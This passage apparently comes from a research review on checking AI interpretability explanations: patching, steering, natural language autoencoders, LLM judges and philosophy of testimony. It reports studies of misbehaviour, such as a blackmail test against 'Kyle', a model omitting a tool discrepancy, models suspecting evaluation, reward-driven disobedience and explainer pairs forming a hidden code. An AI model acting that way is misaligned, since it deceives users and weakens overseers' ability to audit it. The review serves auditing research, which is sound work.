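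Activation patching tests a more specific prediction. The auditor runs the model on a question about a Californian city and copies the activation from that run into the Dallas run. If the activation represents the state, the answer should change to "Sacramento", which is unlikely to happen just because the activation was damaged. However, patching copies everything in the activation. If the original activation held the answer "Austin" and not the intermediate step "Texas", its replacement would hold "Sacramento", and the explanation would pass the test despite being false. To check whether the activation holds the state or the answer, the auditor could patch the same Californian activation into a question about the largest city in the state that contains Dallas. The answer should become "Los Angeles" if the activation represents California, but shift towards "Sacramento" if it holds the earlier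 answer.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, such as one pointing from Texas towards California. It can target one concept and leave the rest of the activation mostly unchanged. But a strong enough push towards California might produce "Sacramento" even if the activation had never represented Texas. Successful steering therefore shows that the network can use such information at that point, but not that it was using it before the change.

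Anthropic researchers did a version of this experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses it as its example of a good check. The researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and substituted one for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have exposed a wrong explanation, because the answer came from Haiku and not from the explainer. But Šekrst and Geld note that the features belonged to a second network, built to imitate Haiku with parts that are easier to inspect, so the explanation still relies to some extent on the two networks working alike.

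Intervention can also produce a score for a neuron's label. Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the network's next-token predictions moved. They compared this movement with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

They measured both changes with Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score of 1 means the network behaves as it did with the real activations, and 0 means the label is no better than a constant. This scoring takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

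Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect a model's answers as their labels suggest. For neurons labelled as responding to years, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. Across the concepts they tested, they found little or no sign that the labelled neurons had such effects. This doesn't prove that the labels misdescribe what activates the neurons, because one neuron may be too small a part of the network to change an answer by itself. But it does mean that an auditor can't infer a neuron's role from a high prediction score.

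### Rebuilding an activation from its explanation

For an NLA, the check is part of the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and repeat these steps over a large body of text:

1. They run the target model and take an activation *h* from one layer, rescaled to length 1.
2. They insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt where a word's representation would normally go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation *z*.
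3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* without seeing *h* or the original text. It outputs an estimate, AR(*z*).
4. They compute the squared distance between the activation and the estimate, ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that keep it small.

The loss *L* is the average of this distance over many activations and explanations. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

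FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable English. In early experiments that began with unmodified copies, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial style. The FVE is about 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of all training.

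A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information for this reconstructor to pick out roughly the right activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can do this without being true. They imagine one with two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim might be enough to locate the activation. The reconstruction could then be good even if the second claim were false, as long as its wording didn't push the estimate in the wrong direction.

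*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one trained from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. A judge model rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first. One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when everything else was false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

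Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence took up space and, because it was always the same, couldn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. But a false sentence that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

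Nearby words account for much of the score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions. An explanation could therefore score fairly well by quoting the text, and an auditor would learn nothing from it that she couldn't read for herself.

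True information in an explanation can also fail to lower the reconstruction error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor must give a single answer of length 1, and the two remaining directions average to zero, so the expected squared error is 2 whatever it answers, the same as without the explanation.

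Better reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably mean better explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative during training while the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. In three open models, Lek and colleagues found that explanations also became more informative, but unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of maths problems mentioned a plausible solution method increasingly often early in training, then less often as reconstruction kept improving.

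### Testing the claims inside an explanation

A reconstruction score applies to a whole explanation, but an auditor usually cares about one sentence in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to score each claim by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text's subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences were averages, and individual results were so noisy that the method gives only weak evidence about any single claim.

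The test has other problems besides noise. If an explanation mentions Korean history three times, deleting one true mention may not make the reconstruction any worse. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the ordering fits a simpler account, in which the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and true claims are on average the closest. All the claims tested were about the input text, so the result is not direct evidence about other kinds of claims, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

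Replacing a claim with a false alternative is a more precise test than deleting it, because the topic stays the same. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims by a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a related control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstructions held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that they relied on the general topic.

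A reconstruction can also depend heavily on a false claim. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which a false word reliably stood for something else. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the coded words had little effect on its output, but the true claims still affected it.

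Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because shuffling, paraphrasing or translating explanations into French barely reduced the FVE. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, since translating a false claim into French preserves the claim. A separately trained reconstructor is the better test.

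The researchers' practical rule for deciding which claims to believe is to run the NLA on several neighbouring tokens and give more weight to claims that recur. This rule doesn't use the reconstructor. To test it, they took explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim in the final token's explanation. Repeated claims were more likely to be true.

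In one audit, the rule affected how the researchers interpreted explanations that mentioned deception. Claude Opus 4.6 had calculated a sum as 491, received 492 from a rigged calculator tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not at the tokens before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traced the influence of individual features, confirmed that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation.

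Repetition helps most against random errors, since an invented detail is unlikely to appear in ten separate explanations. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer explains them all. If the verbalizer systematically mistakes a contrived plot for suspicion, it will probably do so at every token of the Kyle transcript.

### Steering with an edited explanation

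Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to turn explanations into interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

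Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the explanations to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often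 than it did when steered in a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, that the added direction works like an extra instruction saying even numbers bring a penalty. The weaker reading seems right, because the experiment tests the edit more directly than the original explanation. Pushing a model towards "mouse" might work even if it had not planned a rhyme. A useful control would start from a deliberately false explanation, such as that the model plans to rhyme with "turnip", and edit it to say "mouse" in the same way. If that edit worked equally well, the success of the first edit would not be evidence for the original explanation.

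A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The failure on Opus may therefore mean that the researchers intervened at the wrong layer rather than that the explanation was false.

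### What each check costs and can test

| Check | Main cost | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | A few language-model calls per label | When a neuron or feature is active |
| Ablation, patching or steering | New prompts and repeated runs of the target model | Whether a state affects the output as described |
| Reconstruction | Training two language models, then a short run per explanation | Whether the whole text identifies the activation |
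| Deleting or changing a claim | One more reconstruction per claim | Whether the reconstruction depends on that claim |
| Repetition | A new explanation for each neighbouring token | Whether a claim is stable, whatever it is about |
| Steering with an edited explanation | Two reconstructions and repeated runs of the target model | Whether the edited content can change behaviour |

Checking explanations by reconstruction first requires training an NLA, which takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end chips to raise the FVE of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Testing an explanation by reconstruction takes little compute beyond what is needed to write it. Intervention needs no special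 training, but somebody has to work out what the explanation predicts and design an experiment that could contradict it. An auditor can use the easier checks to discard weak explanations, but only an intervention on the target model can test what a state does.

### Incomplete and rival explanations

An explanation that passes may still leave out most of what matters. A neuron label with a correlation of 0.8 accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the neuron's activity. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. A hidden goal could lie in that 30%, because a small component of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour. An NLA also takes its input from only one layer. For six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA found the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer they trained it on.

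Several explanations can also fit the same results. If a neuron is described as cueing capital letters or as counting sentences, both descriptions predict the same activity on full stops. The Texas and "Austin" explanations likewise predict the same result when the auditor patches in a Californian activation. An experiment can rule out only rivals that predict a different outcome, and the auditor has to think of a rival before she can design an experiment to test it.

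Partial explanations can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations of machine-learning models can support scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them against evidence. The paper is about scientific uses, such as biomedical research, where later experiments can correct a mistaken hypothesis. An auditor can take the same approach by testing the particular claim her decision depends on. For the Kyle report, she could edit the explanation to describe a genuine situation, steer the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether it now resorts to blackmail. If it did, she would know that information about whether the situation is real can affect the model's decision. She would need another experiment to tell whether the original activation represented a suspicion of being tested or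 only the fact that the story was contrived.

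## Who checks the checker

An explainer's success rate depends on who marks its answers, and a check on a single explanation depends on the test and on who reads the result. Explainers produce so much text that researchers often use a judge model to mark the answers and read the test results, and the judge then needs checking too. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims among AI agents, calls this a measurement regress. People can measure a judge's accuracy only against known answers or a better judge, and then they have to measure the better judge's accuracy too.

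### Graders in the NLA study

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on a long chain of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that the NLAs were first trained on. In the auditing test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded Sonnet's reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim an explanation made about the input text was true, and the researchers say it was sometimes wrong. Claude also rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and a separate Claude grader judged whether the rewrites were more realistic. People checked the graders mainly through two rounds of marking by hand.

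In one round, two authors checked the grader that decides whether an explanation mentions a test. They marked 186 explanations and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The grader's hardest task was to separate explanations that refer to an evaluation from those that merely describe an exam-like question. Agreement of 97% still leaves about five disagreements, which could all be missed mentions of a test. If only 20 of the explanations mentioned one, the grader would then have missed a quarter of them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend choosing judges by the average of their success rates on explanations that mention a test and on those that don't, which in this example would be 87.5%.

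False alarms could do more damage, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as suspecting a test if the grader accepted any of the 50 explanations. If false alarms were independent and occurred in only 0.35% of explanations, they would flag 16% of transcripts, the rate Anthropic reported for its tests of destructive coding. Marking 186 explanations can't rule out such a low rate, since even if the grader made no errors on them, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 1.6%. Better evidence comes from real use, where the same procedure rarely flagged anything. It flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. But false alarms could be more common on the exam-like text that is hardest to grade.

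The other round covered 22 auditing reports. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the grader's verdicts matched those of two authors, and then froze it. Because they tuned the rubric to agree on these reports, the agreement is weak evidence of how the grader does on others. Even 22 matches out of 22 on reports that played no part in the tuning would be compatible with an error rate of 13%, which is about as often as auditors with NLAs won without the training data. Most of those wins are probably genuine, because the same grader passed far fewer reports from auditors with other tools. However, the clause that the researchers added for evidence from a model's internals favours reports that cite NLA explanations.

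One result shows how hard it is to find the faulty link in such a chain. In some runs of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test, but the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. One reason is that 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the relevant sentence. However, the explanations of tokens next to that sentence didn't mention a test either. Perhaps the activations there didn't carry the suspicion, or perhaps the NLA left it out. The researchers leave this open, and until someone settles it, an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of suspicion in an NLA's explanations as evidence that a model suspects nothing.

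### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones, and an explainer is right 60% of the time. The share of explanations that the judge accepts is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65,

so the explainer scores 65%. With the same judge, an explainer that was never right would score 20%, and one that was always right would score 95%. The judge overrates explainers that are right less than 80% of the time and underrates better ones, which makes good and bad explainers look more alike than they are.

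Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Let *p* be the share of answers the judge accepts, *q*₁ the share of correct answers it accepts, and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The true success rate is then

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

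In the example, this gives the correct value, (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

The formula requires the judge's error rates, which can't be worked out from its verdicts alone. A score of 65% could also come from a perfect judge and an explainer that is right 65% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. If the set contains 100 correct and 100 wrong explanations, the corrected figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points, however many more explanations the judge marks. With 11 of each, the margin is about 16 points. If people marked 200 random explanations without a judge, the margin would be about 7 points, so even this fairly accurate judge adds only a little precision. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote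 for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough to improve on human marking alone.

The method also assumes that people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. They can do this when checking whether an explanation mentions a test, or whether an oracle has named the word that researchers trained into a model. But nobody can mark the Kyle report as true or false, so researchers have to estimate a judge's error rates on such reports from other kinds of cases.

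Correcting an AI judge's scores with the same error rates for different models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

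The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The quantity *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small mistake in the error rates can become a large one in the result. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to use. Testers who measure a judge's error rates on an oracle's one-word answers likewise shouldn't reuse those rates for an NLA's paragraphs.

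### Judges from the same family

A judge's error rates can also depend on how closely it is related to the explainer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. This happens because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Suppose the judge in the example shares so many of the explainer's misconceptions that it accepts 60% of the wrong explanations instead of 20%. The explainer's score rises to 81%. If testers then correct the score using the old error rates, they get 81% again and will think they have confirmed the score.

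*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families even after adjustment for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge and a Mistral judge both had more trouble with Gemma's answers, so a shared model family doesn't explain that failure.

A reviewer from a different model family is usually the better choice, but it may share some of the first model's errors. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model reviewed answers that the first had given under the influence of misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, a reviewer from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74%. A reviewer from another family did better than the same-family reviewer on three of the four kinds of cue. *Pramana* cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong,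 they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Such agreement was more common within a family, but it also appeared between models from different companies whose training data overlapped.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using one language model to judge another is always circular and that no amount of calibration can fix it. This seems too strong. If people have graded enough of an explainer's answers to know how often the judge is wrong about them, they can use the judge's verdicts even if both models belong to the same family. The judging becomes circular when all the grades come from models in that family.

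### Epistemic circularity and bootstrapping

The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it defends a source of belief with premises that people accept because of that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives his example of a track record for sense perception, in which someone lists many occasions when she perceived something correctly and concludes that perception is reliable. But she can only confirm that she was correct by perceiving again. Her argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion isn't one of her premises, but someone who trusts a crystal ball could defend its reliability in the same way.

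A Claude-based explainer whose record was graded only by Claude comes close to this. The two models are separate, so the judge may catch the explainer's random mistakes. But if both inherited the same error about what a model's suspicion looks like, the judge will mark the explainer's mistakes about suspicion as correct, and the record will overstate its accuracy on that subject.

Jonathan Vogel describes a driver named Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and thought it plainly illegitimate. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* develops one diagnosis, that her investigation is "no-lose", meaning that no reading could have counted against the gauge.

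Testers can find out whether their validation is no-lose by giving the judge descriptions of a different model, as *The Model Organism Lottery* did. If the judge accepts them all, its approval is worthless. If it rejects most of them, the validation is better than Roxanne's. But planted falsehoods may be easier to spot than the explainer's own mistakes, which a judge from the same model family is poorly suited to catch. The philosopher David James Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake is more general, because people shouldn't rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On his view, a judge of unknown accuracy is no more trustworthy when it grades an unrelated company's explainer.

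Stewart Cohen's problem of easy knowledge also arises for single judgments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes someone who believes a table is red because it looks red. A red table can't be a white table under a red light, so she deduces that the lighting hasn't fooled her, although she never looked at the lamp. An auditor could treat the Kyle report the same way, reasoning that if Opus 4.6 really suspected a test, the explainer wasn't merely reacting to a contrived plot. But the auditor can't use the report to rule out the mistake that would make it false. Asking another Claude model whether the report is convincing adds little, because the plot would look contrived to that model too.

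Cohen traces easy knowledge to the assumption that a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows it is reliable. Rejecting that assumption leads to the problem of the criterion: people would have to know that a source is reliable before they could know which of its outputs are true, but they would have to know that some of its outputs are true before they could know that it is reliable. Anthropic's use of NLAs contains a small version of this circle. NLAs helped to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and Opus 4.6 marked the reports that show how useful NLAs are. Its marks may well be right, since recognising a correct report is much easier than auditing a model. But those marks can't reassure anyone who wanted the audit because they distrusted Opus 4.6.

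The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists the three responses Chisholm distinguished. Particularists start from cases they are sure of and work out a method from them. Methodists start from a method and use it to judge cases. Sceptics deny that either starting point is available. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) found every solution unappealing.

### Where the checking can stop

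The problem is hardest for perception as a whole, because people have nothing else to check it with. Explainers are more like Roxanne's gauge, which she could test with a dipstick. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes a similar point about judge models, arguing that people should ask what ends the particular chain of checks in front of them rather than who verifies the verifier in general.

A particularist would check the judge against cases marked by hand, which is the most useful place to start. This gives the judge's error rates, which nothing further up the chain of checkers can provide. Published circuits have contained errors, though, so the human answers may also be wrong. In the NLA study, the people who marked the explanations had also developed the method, so marking by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The cases nobody marked may also differ from the ones people did.

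Direct experiments on the network provide evidence that a judge reading text doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that judges miss defects when they can't see the relevant evidence, and recommends checking repairs with an instrument outside the loop. An experiment provides such a check only if people can read its outcome without the explainer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, they measured the effect with the NLA and its grader, the same tools they wanted to validate. They had computed the direction of the push by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a control prompt. If that direction represented only the topic of testing, and not suspicion of being tested, NLA explanations would still have mentioned tests more often. By contrast, anyone can read an email and see whether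 the model threatens Kyle, although the email alone can't show what the original activation represented.

A small program can take over part of the reading. *Grading the Graders* proposes that a language model translate a claim into a form ordinary code can test, that the result of the test settle the verdict, and that a person set the standard and audit the judge. Code can check whether a model answered with an even number, or whether changing an activation changed the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used simple text matching to count references to languages in NLA explanations of five transcripts in which the model switched language. Such programs are short enough for people to inspect, and they don't share Claude's misconceptions.

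The weak point is translating claims into code. Matching the word "Russian" shows that an explanation mentions Russian, but not that the model was thinking about it, and there is no agreed way to turn "the model suspects a test" into code. Language models also can't be trusted to say which claims code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on 73 rules from a deployed credit agent, and all of them tended to overstate what code could check. The sample is small, but the paper's advice to establish a checker's scope by running it is sensible.

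Another option is to let several sources support one another, as in coherentist epistemology. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations generally agreed with sparse autoencoder features, although the comparison was imprecise because the explanations were often more specific. Such agreement adds more evidence when the sources make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a rare hidden goal, the second alarm was informative because the two tools' errors were unrelated, and it would have added nothing if the second tool had repeated every mistake of the first. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement alone can't distinguish independent reasoning from shared training, and proposes testing for dependence by examining the pattern of models' errors. Researchers again need cases with known answers to identify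 those errors.

Externalists deny that the regress has to stop before people can know anything, because they think a judge has to be reliable but nobody has to show that it is. Alston accepted this but complained that it offers "a stone instead of bread", because the same conditional defence is available for any source, however bad. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* defends reliabilists by denying that their theory lets Roxanne justify her conclusion.

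The externalist reply works against a sceptic who thinks nobody can learn anything from an explainer until every checker has a checker. But it doesn't help a company tell a reliable judge model from an unreliable one when both approve of its explainer. Every audit has to take something for granted, such as that the software copied the right activations. The philosopher Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to assumptions that inquiry can't do without. That entitlement doesn't cover a judge model's accuracy, because auditors can check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

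## Whether an explainer's word counts as testimony

An auditor who cannot check an explanation may still believe it on the explainer's word, as patients believe doctors and visitors believe strangers who give them directions. Philosophers call such statements testimony. They disagree about what a hearer needs to be justified in believing testimony, and about whether a machine can give it.

### Reasons to trust a speaker

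The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts the main positions by what they require of the hearer. Reductionists hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable that don't ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to think the statement false. The view goes back to David Hume, and its main purpose is to rule out gullibility. If positive reasons weren't required, someone could justifiably believe an unknown blogger just because nothing counted against him.

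Global reductionists ask for evidence that people's statements are true in general. That evidence is hard to collect, because confirming what Alice says may require trusting Bill, and few people have time to check history or medicine for themselves. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability, since people are much better at reporting their taste in music than at reporting on politics. Local reductionists therefore ask for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. Their critics reply that a visitor seems justified in following a stranger's directions although she knows almost nothing about him, and that three-year-olds learn from parents whose reliability they have never tested.

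Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, believe others, and sense when not to believe them. In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be a report in English that tigers ate some of their friends. The person who finds it has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational because she has no idea how aliens use such sentences.

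An untested explainer's output is closer to the alien notebook than to the stranger's directions. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists the background evidence that supports ordinary trust. People act on what others tell them, so errors tend to come to light. Liars risk their reputations, usually for little gain. Hearers reject plainly implausible statements, and a stranger who doesn't know the way usually says so. Little of this applies to an untested explainer. An error about a hidden state may never come to light, and plausibility is a weak filter for a language model's text, which is usually plausible whether or not it is true. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles, which had no training in expressing uncertainty, often answered even when their confidence was low.

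### How the positions fit the two grounds

Both kinds of reductionist would want a track record. A global reductionist would ask how often explainers are right in general, but explainers differ so much that the answer would be nearly useless. A local reductionist would ask how often this explainer is right about this kind of claim, and would face the problem of choosing a reference class. She would also reject a record that rests only on another AI's word, for much the same reason that philosophers worry about epistemic circularity.

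Non-reductionism seems to require neither a track record nor case-by-case evidence before trusting an explainer, but a known error rate defeats that default trust. Non-reductionists and reductionists have equal reason to doubt an oracle that fails to name the secret word 79% of the time. They disagree only about an explainer that nobody has tested, and the alien notebook example makes trusting such an explainer by default look reckless.

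Local reductionism requires reasons to trust the speaker on a particular occasion. It can be mistaken for a demand for case-by-case evidence, but most such evidence bears directly on the claim. Suppose Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a card from Joan arrives with an Arkansas postmark. The card makes Mary's word almost unnecessary, though it doesn't make her a better witness. Similarly, a successful experiment on the target model makes an explainer's word almost unnecessary.

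Some evidence about a single occasion concerns the speaker. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is blindfolded. Claude Code was in the speaker's position when it described four circuits without loading the networks that contained them. An auditor can test for this by giving an explainer the same question with activations from an unrelated prompt. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the activations, and she should ignore it even if the explainer's record is good.

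### Testimony, instrument reading or something else

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes the philosopher Christopher Green's argument that machines can give testimony. Suppose one auditor learns from a colleague that a model's secret word is "moon", and another learns it from an oracle. On Green's account, the two beliefs have the same content and the same standing as knowledge, draw on the same ability to understand language, and feel the same to the people who hold them. If so, there is no point in putting the second belief in a separate category.

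Freiman (2024) replies that this erases a distinction on which theories of testimony depend. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* identifies three things that these theories expect of a testifier: an intention to inform, responsibility for the truth of what she says, and a capacity to be trusted and not merely relied on. Fricker accordingly calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that travellers who find out that a machine produced them still have good grounds for believing the train times. A more serious weakness in Green's argument is that all his similarities are on the hearer's side, so they explain why a fluent explanation is easy to believe without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

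Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines can't testify, because nobody can hold a machine responsible and so it can't assert anything. They follow Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of leaving doesn't grasp what he has said. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. If someone then disputes the claim, they regard saying "the machine said so" as an excuse, not a justification.

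An explainer's output seems to have some value even if nobody vouches for it, as Brandom's own best-known example suggests. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot doesn't understand the words, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a measuring instrument. That inference needs a reliable correlation but nobody's guarantee. Sparrow and Flenady nearly concede this when they say that a person with a record of sound judgment may be able to vouch for a machine because she has observed its reliability over time. They are then asking for a track record and a named person who answers for it. Naming a person is still useful, because someone who will take the blame for a bad audit has a motive to measure the record properly. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that people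 who publicly assert something should stake some reputation on it.

If an explainer resembles the parrot, a theory of instruments might be enough. Ernest Sosa holds that an instrument's reading justifies a belief if the instrument is reliable and the user has a sound basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work repeatedly. This view is close to computational reliabilism and also favours track records as evidence. Freiman (2023) objects that theories of instruments were designed for devices like fuel gauges, and assess whether the needle is reliable without considering the content of a sentence. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for ordinary-language statements from non-human sources.

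Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that Freiman doesn't say when such beliefs are justified. Freiman's later definition of "AI-testimony" doesn't settle this either. It requires that an AI generate the statement with no person directly involved, that the hearer experience it much as she would a person's statement, and that the statement be true. As written, the definition doesn't require reliability, so an oracle that named the right word by luck would give the auditor knowledge.

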